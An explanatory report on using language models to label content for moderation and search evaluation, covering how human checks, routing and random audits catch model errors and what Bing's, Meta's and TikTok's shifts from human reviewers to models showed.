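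The adjustment raises the score when the models disagree among themselves, because it treats their disagreement as noise that hides a common signal. That is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know whether people and models respond to similar things. But a platform has to act on individual labels, which still contain the noise, so the higher score doesn't mean that the labels were more usable.

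Piot and colleagues also tested whether the models' labels ranked hate speech filters in the same order as human labels did. They made artificial filters by randomly flipping different shares of the human labels, then scored each filter against the human and model labels. Nemo's ranking closely matched the human one, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 or higher. DeepSeek's labels largely reversed the order on one collection (−0.75).

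This suggests that some models are good enough to compare systems even when their individual labels are unreliable. But the artificial filters differed only in how many random errors they made, so almost any labels that clearly correlated with the human ones would rank them correctly. Real filters also differ in the kinds of errors they make. If a filter and a model rater both miss coded insults, the rater will score the filter too highly.

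The models were small and compressed, and they received no definition of hate speech, so their poor agreement is weak evidence of how a strong model would perform with a full policy. Omar and colleagues provide more relevant evidence because they gave their models the guidelines for each dataset and included much stronger models. Still, none passed for hate speech, where human agreement was 0.53.

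### The standard for a written rule

All three replacement tests use the raters' labels as the standard, so they can't detect a mistake that the model and the raters share. For example, a model that removed the Argentine poem would have agreed with both frontline reviewers.

The tests can also penalise a model for following the procedure. On Cisco's piracy question, a model that applied the constitution correctly would have agreed with only one of the four raters. If the data contained many such questions, the model could fail a replacement test by labelling them correctly.

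Under a prescriptive procedure, the better standard is a set of labels from someone with the authority to interpret the rules, ideally citing the passage that justifies each label. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test that compares the model with a single expert. For search results, the people who made the searches may be a better authority than any expert, and Bing has used their labels as the standard.

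The organisation should then compare the model with the arrangement it would replace, whether one reviewer or a panel of three. It should count mistakes separately for each kind of violation, because a model with fewer mistakes overall may make nearly all of them on one kind of post. The organisation also needs a different reviewer for appeals, since the model will usually repeat its first answer.

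## Whether people who check a model's labels catch its errors

Organisations that use a model to label items often have people check its labels. The errors those people catch depend on which items they see and whether they know the model's label before they decide.

| Arrangement | What people do | Errors they can find | Errors they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | See the model's label, then confirm or change it | Obvious slips | Wrong labels that look plausible |
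| Blind comparison | Label the item without seeing the model's label, which someone then compares with theirs | Errors on any item where the person and the model differ | Mistakes that the person and the model share |
| Routing | Label only the items on which the models seem unsure | Errors on doubtful items | Confident errors |
| Random audit | Label a random sample | Common kinds of error, and how frequent they are | Almost every individual error, because most items are outside the sample |

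### When the model's answer is already on the screen

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested people's review of a model's labels on a subjective task, with 350 crowd workers and 7,000 annotations. Most of the experiment used quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines during the pandemic. Five workers tagged each quote with themes from a codebook of 20 labels, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

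In the experiment, one group of workers saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels listed under the quote as "suggested tags", and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. For the fourth group, the software had already highlighted GPT-4's choices on the form.

The suggestions did not save time. Workers without them spent an average of 54 seconds per quote, while those with them spent 66 to 79. Part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the community better, but they failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as workers without them.

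Workers' labels moved much closer to GPT-4's when they saw its suggestions. When people worked alone, their majority labels included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. This rose to between 81% and 87% when they saw the suggestions, whether or not they knew that the suggestions came from AI. The change affected what the data seemed to show about the community. In the unaided labels, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination, with 4 quotes. Among workers who saw the plain list of tags, it had 19, the same number as the wish to get back to normal.

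Schroeder and colleagues also scored GPT-4's labels against both sets of human labels. The average F1 was 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama 3.1's score rose just as much when people saw its suggestions instead. A test of whether a model can replace human raters would inflate the model's score in the same way if the raters had seen its answers.

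The unaided labels were not necessarily better. With 20 labels to consider, people can overlook some that apply, and seeing GPT-4's labels may have reminded them. The experiment had no expert labels to show which set was more accurate. But the 0.79 is not independent evidence of GPT-4's accuracy, because GPT-4 helped to produce the labels it was scored against.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that were presented as an AI's extractions from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in them. Because they knew the correct answers, they could count the errors that people missed.

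| Planted error | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped number, such as a wrong digit | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the written rules | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, yet most people accepted figures that broke them. This is worrying for long procedures, where many of a model's errors are misapplied rules. A reviewer can spot a mistyped number by comparing it with the table, but to spot a misapplied exception, they have to know the exception and work through it, which takes most of the effort the model was supposed to save.

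The 31% is only a rough guide because it comes from very few tables. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so some of these people might have made the same mistake alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that excessive reliance on a machine's output, known as *automation bias*, seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Trained moderators might do better than crowd workers.

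Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, when they had to enter the right number after each rejection. A moderation tool that requires a written reason only when a reviewer overrules the model could have the same effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and people were no more careful when the first three suggestions were all wrong than when they were all correct.

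Reviewers catch even fewer errors if they see only the posts a model has flagged. They can restore a harmless post, but they never see the violations the model missed.

### Which disagreements the suggestions remove

People who see the same suggestions agree with one another more. That is an improvement if the suggestions remove arbitrary differences, and a loss if they remove differences of interpretation that the organisation wanted to record.

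In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), eighteen volunteers marked events in surveillance-style videos. They recorded when each event began and ended, what it was, and whether it was normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five with a model's suggestions already filled in.

The suggestions made people 23% faster on average. They also reduced the spread in the start times people marked for events by 27%, and in the end times by 42%. The variety of labels hardly changed, as measured by *entropy*, which is zero when everyone gives the same label and grows as the labels spread out. For event labels, entropy was 1.18 without suggestions and 1.17 with them, and for the choice between normal and abnormal, it fell from 0.64 to 0.60. Most of the disagreement that disappeared was therefore about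 exactly when an event started or stopped, which is usually arbitrary.

These volunteers were much less passive than Schroeder and colleagues' study of crowd workers might suggest. They left only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and relabelled half. The suggestions may have been poor enough to keep people alert. Drawing segments is also slow manual work, so a rough suggested segment can save time even if the person changes its label.

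Nobody deleted a suggested segment, so the model may still have influenced which events people recorded. Entropy measures only how spread out the labels are, so it would stay the same if a group moved from 70% "normal" to 70% "abnormal". Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that 18 people are too few to rule out the loss of a minority's interpretation.

### Labelling before seeing the model's answer

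People who choose a label before seeing the model's label cannot anchor on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when they had to make their own decision first.

Duolingo, the language-learning company, used this approach to label what short sentences imply about their speaker, for example that the speaker is an adult, a parent or a vegetarian (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026, *WhoSaidIt*). In each of 11 languages, a trained annotator labelled the sentences independently. A senior expert then examined selected cases where the annotator and a model disagreed, along with a random sample of labels. The annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence against it. The models helped the team find cases that people had overlooked.

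The random sample matters because comparing labels misses any sentence to which the annotator and the model gave the same wrong label. The model's label could also sway the expert who settles a disagreement, so it would be safer to hide which label came from the model.

Blind comparison saves no labour on the items it covers, because a person still labels every one. It is better suited to making reference labels than to labelling millions of queued posts.

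A tool can also help reviewers without giving them an answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people checking facts in AI-written text. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its label, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A moderation tool could similarly show the relevant rule and the earlier messages in a conversation, and leave the verdict to the reviewer.

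### Sending only uncertain items to people

Routing saves labour by accepting some or most of the model's labels without human review. Jain and colleagues found that choosing between AI and human ratings based on the AI's confidence gave better results than using either alone. But it is hard to know when a model's confidence is reliable.

Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, tested routing on search clarification. When a query is ambiguous, a search engine may show a question with several answers to click, and raters score these panels from 1 to 5. Four models each gave a score and said how confident they were. The system took the majority score and then applied two conditions:

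- If the models' average confidence was high and their confidence levels were close together, it accepted the score.
- If their average confidence was low or their confidence levels were far apart, it sent the item to a person.

Tavakoli and Zamani used a tenth of the data to choose the thresholds that required the least human work while keeping a weighted kappa of at least 0.7 with the human labels. For ratings of which panel people preferred, the system accepted an item if average confidence was at least 90% and the standard deviation was at most 14 points. This reduced the number of items left for people by 45%. For four other kinds of rating, the reduction was between 24% and 30%.

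The combined labels reached a kappa of 0.757 on the preference ratings, compared with 0.330 for the best single model. But the experiment only simulated human review. When the system sent an item for review, the researchers filled in the majority label that crowd workers had given it earlier. They scored the system against those same labels, so more than half of its ratings were guaranteed to count as correct.

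In the published counts, 239 of the 1,034 preference ratings still differed from the human majority. All 239 must be among the roughly 465 that the system accepted without human review, so about half of the accepted ratings differed from the majority, most by only one point. Single models matched the majority on at most 39% of all items, so high confidence did pick out somewhat easier items, but it was far from guaranteeing a match.

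One weakness is that the system compared the models' confidence levels but not their answers. If two models chose 5, one chose 3, one chose 2 and all four reported 95% confidence, the system would accept the 5. The models were also old, and some were small. Newer models may report their confidence more accurately.

Comparing the answers directly would fix that weakness, but it would still miss items on which every model confidently makes the same mistake, which happens often. Lowering the thresholds would not help either, because it would save labour by accepting even more labels that no person has checked. A team that uses routing therefore needs to audit a random sample of the items that the system accepts.

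### Spending experts' time on the rules

When an expert corrects one doubtful label, the next similar item will probably be just as doubtful. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead used disagreement between models to decide which parts of a codebook experts should help clarify.

Two specialists in maths education had spent six months developing a codebook for what tutors do in online lessons, with 29 labels. The researchers took its earliest version and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 new remarks by tutors. For each remark, they calculated disagreement as

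D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of models that chose a given label, the sum covers all the labels chosen, and n is the number of models. D is 0 when all six models agree and 1 when all six choose different labels. If three choose one label and three choose another, D is 1 / 2.585 ≈ 0.39.

The experts then gave three kinds of help with the disputed remarks, and a model used their input to revise the codebook. To test each version, the researchers had the six models apply it to 4,032 other remarks and compared the models' combined labels with the experts'.

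| What the experts did | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the first codebook | Not reported | 53.4% |
| Edited revisions that a model had drafted | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Answered a model's questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Labelled disputed remarks and explained why | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Developed the codebook over six months | About 300 hours, including labelling | 57.8% |

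Having experts edit the model's drafts achieved almost nothing. The drafts were guesses about which side of a disputed boundary the experts favoured, and the edits did not make up for the guesswork. When the experts labelled the remarks themselves, they made their judgements without seeing the models' labels, and the model then turned their reasons into rules.

This is a reason to change one step in Berlin and Swanda's method for improving a constitution. The person should probably rule on a disputed conversation before seeing the model's draft.

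The comparison is biased in favor of the quicker methods. Both experts had already finished the six-month project, so they applied what they had learned from it during their three hours. They also spent much less time on editing drafts than on the other two tasks. They never revised labels they had already agreed on, so the final codebook may have scored lower where their rules had since changed.

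As with routing, the experts also saw only remarks on which the models disagreed, so they never saw the errors on which the models agreed. On the ten labels with the least disagreement, the best revision raised F1 from 0.660 to only 0.727, so the models were still often wrong even where they disagreed least. But unlike correcting a single label, clarifying a rule can also fix the labels of similar items that no person sees.

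### Correcting a rate with a random audit

A random audit can find confident errors because it does not depend on the model to choose the items. It can also correct an overall rate. Suppose a model labels 100,000 posts and flags 8% of them as harassment. People then label a random 1,000 without seeing the model's answers. They find 25 violations that the model missed and 10 posts that it wrongly flagged, so the model's rate is too low by 15 in 1,000:

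corrected rate = 8% + (25 − 10) / 1,000 = 9.5%

The model has labelled every post, so only the correction is uncertain. To find the margin of error, count each missed violation as +1, each wrong flag as −1 and every other post as 0. The variance of these numbers is 0.035 − 0.015² ≈ 0.0348, and the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.0348 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012

The corrected rate is therefore 9.5%, plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. If the team had ignored the model and used only the human labels, with 95 violations in the sample, the margin would have been

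1.96 × √(0.095 × 0.905 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 points. People would have to label about 2,500 posts to match the corrected estimate without the model's help. Statisticians call this kind of correction *prediction-powered inference*. It works best when the model is usually right. In this example, if people disagreed with the model on more than about 9% of posts, the simple correction would be less precise than the human sample alone.

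The correction fixes the estimated rate but does not change the individual wrong decisions. If the sample is typical, the model has mislabelled about 3,500 of the 100,000 posts, and the audit has found 35 of them. About 1,000 of these mislabelled posts are harmless ones that were wrongly flagged, and people recheck only the 10 in the sample.

An audit also goes wrong if the auditors can see the model's labels. Suppose they catch only 31% of its errors, as people did with rule violations in Beck and colleagues' experiment. They would find about 8 missed violations and 3 wrong flags, and the corrected rate would be 8.5%, plus or minus 0.6 points. This estimate would be less accurate but look more precise, and its range would exclude the true rate of 9.5%.

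Auditors' own mistakes also distort the results. Among 1,000 posts with 95 violations, an auditor who wrongly flags 2% of the harmless posts adds about 18 false violations. The model would then appear to have missed nearly twice as many violations as it did, and the corrected violation rate would rise to about 11%. Getting a second blind label for every post where the auditor and the model disagree would catch many of these mistakes and require a few dozen extra labels.

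### Audits that run continuously

A 95% margin is valid for one calculation planned in advance. If a team recalculates it every day and stops when the result looks precise enough, it has many chances to stop when the result happens to be misleading, so the true rate will be outside the margin more than 5% of the time.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for audits of this kind. The method produces a range that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every point in the audit. The team can therefore check the results at any time and stop when the range is narrow enough.

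The method also lets the team audit some items more often than others. In a simplified version, every item starts with a predicted rate based on the models' labels. If a person audits the item, its contribution to the average becomes

prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of audit

Suppose the software gives a post a 10% chance of being a violation and audits such posts one time in five. If the auditor finds a violation, the post contributes 0.1 + 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.6. This number is large because the post also represents similar posts that nobody audited. The full method uses earlier audits to learn how much weight to give the models.

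Every item must have some chance of being audited by a person. If a routing system never sends people the items the model is confident about, no weighting can reveal the errors among them. If audits are random and could select any item, the range stays valid even when the models are badly wrong, as it did in a simulation where all the models failed together on about 8% of items.

In another simulation, choosing which items to audit by how much the models disagreed did markedly worse than auditing every item with equal probability. Models can disagree about items on which people's labels are easy to predict, and auditing those items adds little. Auditing most often where earlier audits showed that human labels were hard to predict worked better.

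The method needed 616 human labels to estimate the share of misinformation in a collection of news headlines within a range ten percentage points wide. The best existing method needed 742. Across the experiments, the method needed roughly 10% to 25% fewer labels.

The guarantee assumes that human labels contain no errors and that the mix of items stays the same. Neither assumption is safe in moderation, where reviewers contradict their own earlier labels and offenders change tactics. A team would need to check its auditors' labels separately and start a new estimate whenever the rules or the mix of items changed.

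## What happened when companies moved review from people to models

Microsoft has used language models for most of its measurements of Bing's search quality since late 2022, alongside expert human raters. By June 2026, Meta had moved about half of its content reviews to models. Both companies report that the models make fewer mistakes than people. Microsoft checked this against labels from the people who had done the searches, while Meta compares its models with its own experienced reviewers.

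### Bing and the people who did the searching

Search companies usually pay people to rate results for other people's searches. Someone who types the name of a bank probably wants the bank's home page, but a rater might prefer an informative article about the bank. If most raters misread such searches, hiring more of them will not help.

*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Bing dealt with this problem. Bing collected labels from employees and contractors during their ordinary searches, and from members of the public who sent feedback. For each search, it recorded what the person was looking for and which results they marked as good, neutral or bad. This produced about 2.5 million pairs of results, from about fifty countries, in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. A rater who scores both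 results in a pair is right if the one the searcher preferred gets the higher score.

| Rater | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Relative cost | Relative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 | 1/15 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 | 1/100 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 | 10 |

GPT-4 was only about 3% more accurate than the employees, but it cost about 1/160 as much. Thomas and colleagues all worked for Microsoft. They did not publish the accuracy of the typical crowd workers, so the table does not show how often even the best rater was wrong.

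Bing could tell that the model was better than its raters only because the reference labels came from a different source. If it had used the crowd workers' labels as the reference, every case where the model's label matched the searcher's needs better than theirs would have counted as a mistake by the model. Microsoft also retrained parts of Bing's ranking software on the model's labels, and relevance improved by about as much as it normally did in six months.

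Bing also used the searchers' labels to choose its prompt. Thomas and colleagues show why this was necessary in an experiment on 3,000 pairs of queries and documents from a public collection, labelled by the people who wrote the queries. They reworded their best prompt in 42 ways, and agreement with the human labels ranged from kappa 0.50 to 0.72. Nothing in the wording showed which versions would do well. Some popular techniques reduced agreement, such as asking the model to imitate five separate raters, which lowered kappa by 0.13 on average. Asking it to rate a page's topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall score raised kappa by 0.21.

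A prompt that performs best on one set of documents may do so by chance. To check this, Thomas and colleagues randomly split the documents in half 1,000 times, each time picking the best rewording on one half and testing it on the other. The chosen rewording beat the original prompt in 989 splits.

After the switch, Bing had trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent work every week, and specialists investigated any change in how often the assessors and the model disagreed. Large changes were rare, and the specialists sided with the model about as often as with the assessors. Bing also had the model relabel a fixed set of queries regularly, so that engineers would notice if its labels drifted.

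Thomas and colleagues concede that this was in some ways an easy case. GPT-4 was rating web pages, the kind of text it had learned from. The test searches also came with a description of what the person wanted. Ordinary queries lack one, and the researchers expect the labels to be less accurate without it. Moderation also has no equivalent of the searcher. The author of a post and the person who reported it may both know what it meant, but neither is a neutral judge of whether it broke the rules.

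Bing's arrangements may have changed since 2024. Google still used human raters in 2026, by Rijo's account.

### Meta's transition in 2026

Meta was testing language models for enforcement by 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test in which a model was better than both the existing software and human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities. In March 2026, Meta announced that the change would take place over "the next few years" and reported some early results. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, while making over 60% fewer mistakes.

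The change went faster than that timetable suggested. By June, language models were handling about half of the review requests that had previously gone to people, and Meta wanted to automate 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) attributes these figures to the Financial Times. Both figures are shares of review work, but some coverage reported them as a plan to cut jobs, as in the headline *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

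*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) reports that, according to the Financial Times's sources, Meta mainly wanted to save billions of dollars to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denied this and said the models did better work. Some employees thought the rollout was too fast and that Meta had too few measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected these criticisms too. At about the same time, it told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own new model, Muse Spark.

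Meta also cut 8,000 of its own jobs in May, including some on the teams responsible for harmful content, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article from APC, an international network of digital rights groups. The article argues that the danger is greatest in countries where Meta's moderation was already weak and online abuse has led to violence offline.

Reuters reported in August that Meta had planned to go further. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) describes a project that explored cutting some teams by up to 60%. Meta cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped. *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, adds that changes to Meta's internal code rose by 220% in a year, while new or updated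 features that reached users rose by only 36%. The plan covered Meta's staff in general, so its failure doesn't show that models were bad at content review. The figures do show that AI can greatly increase the amount of work done at Meta without improving results to match.

*Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July, Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only through more AI. In March, Meta had said that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Both could be true if users have to get past an automated stage before a person looks at the appeal, but users who give up at that stage never get a human decision.

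Wallace also describes errors during the autumn elections. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its posts. It also complained that Meta's translation software had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about Lula's opponent. A court ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally. In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on the coalition's national day of action. Meta first said the cause was unusually heavy activity on the account. The next day, it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts.

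These failures were serious, but they are weak evidence about model raters, because translating comments and detecting suspicious account activity are different tasks from applying a written policy to a post. Meta's response in Brazil is more relevant. Meta told the court that people would review any automatic restriction on the two campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, a guarantee that ordinary users who lose an account don't have.

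In November, Meta employees gave the Guardian a more direct account of content review, which Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the AI systems often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Staff worked in "skeleton teams", and one employee who tried to report a problem to certain teams found that they no longer existed. Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

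Meta replied that in its latest tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. It had already given the same two figures in June, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta did not name the model it had tested, so the figures may not describe the one now in use.

The employees' accounts don't show how common these errors are, because staff tend to hear about the cases that go wrong. Worry about their jobs may also affect what they say. Meta has an interest in reporting few errors, so its figures need the same scrutiny.

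### What Meta's test results compare

Meta's March result for sexual solicitation would be impressive if the human reviewers and the system reviewed the same posts. If reviewers removed 100 posts, 90 would break the rules and 10 would not, given a 10% share of wrongful removals. A system that found twice as many violations and cut that share to 4% would remove 180 violating posts and only seven or eight others.

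But Meta did not say whether the models and the reviewers had seen the same posts. Software can examine far more posts than reviewers can, and if it does, it will find more violations even if it judges each post no better. Solicitation also seems to have been an unusually good case for the models, since the later averages of 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found are much smaller improvements.

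Wrongful removals could have increased despite those averages, depending on what Meta counts as a mistake. Suppose 1,000 posts include 200 violations, and reviewers catch 150 of them while wrongly removing 50 harmless posts. The models find 10% more violations, or 165. The table shows two ways they could also make 13% fewer mistakes.

| | Reviewers | Models, if only wrongful removals count as mistakes | Models, if missed violations count too |
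|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 150 | 165 | 165 |
| Violations missed | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Harmless posts removed | 50 | about 44 | 52 |
| Mistakes counted | 50 or 100 | about 44 | 87 |

Under the first definition, the models are better both for people who post and for people who report abuse. Under the second, they remove slightly more harmless posts than the reviewers did, and the whole improvement comes from catching more violations. Meta's wording, "fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content", suggests the first definition but does not rule out the second.

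An average can also hide a decline in some languages. Imagine that reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language. Models get 7.5% wrong in languages that make up 70% of the work, and 11.5% wrong in all the others. Their overall error rate is

0.7 × 7.5% + 0.3 × 11.5% = 8.7%

which is 13% lower than the reviewers' rate. Yet in the second group of languages, the models make 15% more mistakes than people do. Meta's average and its employees' complaints could therefore both be accurate. In March, Meta said that its new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before. That describes how many languages the systems handle, and Meta did not publish accuracy figures for each.

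Testing every language separately takes a lot of labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 8.7%, a company would need about 7,900 decisions from people and another 7,900 from the model, if people and the model judged separate samples. Meta could easily collect that many in English, but each smaller language would need about the same number.

It is also unclear which reference labels Meta used to measure the 13%. If they came from its most experienced reviewers, as they do when Meta tests a system before deploying it, the result means that models agree with those reviewers more often than ordinary reviewers do. This is a reasonable test of whether a model applies the policy as Meta intends, and the model often replaces a single ordinary reviewer. But heise online reports that the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so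 they may have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes, which this test would not detect.

It also matters whether the experienced reviewers knew the model's label before choosing their own. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 scored far better when its labels were compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions. Meta did not say in its announcements whether its reviewers had seen the model's labels.

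In one of Meta's March results, user reports of impersonation fell by over 80% for the most impersonated celebrities. This result relied less on reviewers and is closer to Bing's approach, because the evidence comes from people outside the review process. But reports can also fall for other reasons, such as a change to the reporting form, and recognising a fake celebrity account takes less judgement than deciding what counts as harassment.

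### Error rates before and after the change

Meta also publishes figures on all its enforcement. They are useful because they cover real decisions as well as tests, and they began before most of the transition.

In the third quarter of 2025, precision (the share of removals that were correct) was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. At the end of June 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Wrongful removals on Instagram therefore fell from as much as 13% of removals to about 8% while models took on about half of the review requests.

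The improvement in precision is some of the best evidence in Meta's favour, since a general collapse in the quality of removals should have lowered it. It does not show that language models caused the improvement, because older software also removes posts and Meta could have raised precision by removing fewer doubtful ones. Precision also does not count violations that stay up.

People decide whether the sampled removals were correct. Meta sometimes has two people label a sample and a third settle disagreements. It acknowledges that these reviewers make mistakes. The measurement covers most but not all of Meta's enforcement.

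Meta also reports that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post on Facebook and Instagram. This figure and the precision of about 90% describe the same mistakes, but this one gives them as a share of all posts, most of which nobody would think of removing, rather than of removals. At a rate of 0.1%, 100 million of every 100 billion posts would be wrongly removed. An average over several months can also hide a short failure. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

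Meta estimates what its systems miss by measuring *prevalence*, the share of views that go to posts that break the rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in its enforcement.

The fall in nudity may be real, but Meta was also changing how it measures prevalence. People had been labelling the samples, and in March Meta said its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to label them. If the tools that measure nudity miss the same posts as the tools that remove it, measured prevalence will fall even though those posts are still there.

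Meta's figures show how much labelling can affect measured prevalence. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the rise to better training for reviewers and changes to how they worked, which affected how they labelled the samples. The rise was bigger than the fall on Facebook that Meta credits to language models. In the previous quarter, Meta had given largely the same explanation for an increase in bullying and harassment on Facebook. A company that changes its raters and its measurements at the same time can't easily tell which one changed the figures unless it labels some of the same posts with both the old and new methods.

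Rule changes also make comparisons over longer periods unreliable. In January 2025, Meta introduced new definitions and thresholds for violations. The digital rights group SMEX points out that a lower count of violations after that date may only mean that fewer posts qualify.

### TikTok's cuts

TikTok has also cut human moderation. In 2025, it planned to close a trust and safety team of about 150 people in Berlin, and the workers went on strike in July. They objected that they had helped train the systems that would replace them. In August, the company put several hundred similar jobs in London at risk, shortly before staff were due to vote on union recognition. TikTok said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using more technology. The workers' union argued that the AI was not ready and that users would be less safe.

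TikTok supported its decision by saying that automated systems already made more than 85% of its removals. Like Meta's "half of review requests", this figure measures how much work the software does. It doesn't show how many of the removals were right, or how the software handles the harder cases that staff in Berlin and London used to review.

### What EU law requires

The European Union requires platforms to publish some of the figures missing from these announcements. Under Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, companies that use automated moderation must report indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. Article 42 requires the largest platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, to report every six months and break these indicators down by official EU language. In 2026, Meta moved its own enforcement reports to a six-month schedule to match.

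A breakdown by language could only partly test the employees' complaint about languages other than English. The duty covers Polish and Portuguese but not Hindi or Bengali, so it does little to help the South Asian users APC is worried about.

The Act also does not define an error. A platform could have people relabel a random sample of decisions or count the decisions it reversed on appeal, and the two methods could give very different error rates. Suppose a system removes 10,000 posts and 900 of the removals are wrong. If a third of the 900 affected users appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the platform reverses 240 decisions. It could then report an error rate of 2.4%, although the true rate is 9%. Making appeals harder would lower the reported rate further.

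The law is stricter about complaints than about first decisions. A platform may let a model remove a post without human involvement, but it must give the user reasons and say whether it used automation. If the user complains through the platform's internal system, Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the decision and forbids the platform from making it "solely on the basis of automated means". An appeals process run entirely by AI, like the one Constantin describes, would break this rule if it were the only process available to users in the EU.

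This duty gives users some protection from a model that repeats its first answer, but how much depends on what the staff do. A reviewer who sees the model's label and reasons may approve them without working through the rule, as most people did with the rule violations in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The Act does not require the reviewer to decide before seeing the model's answer.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

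Losing one comment probably doesn't meet that threshold, but losing an account that someone needs to earn a living might. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The change would make fully automated decisions about accounts easier to justify under the GDPR, but the Digital Services Act would still require human supervision of complaints.
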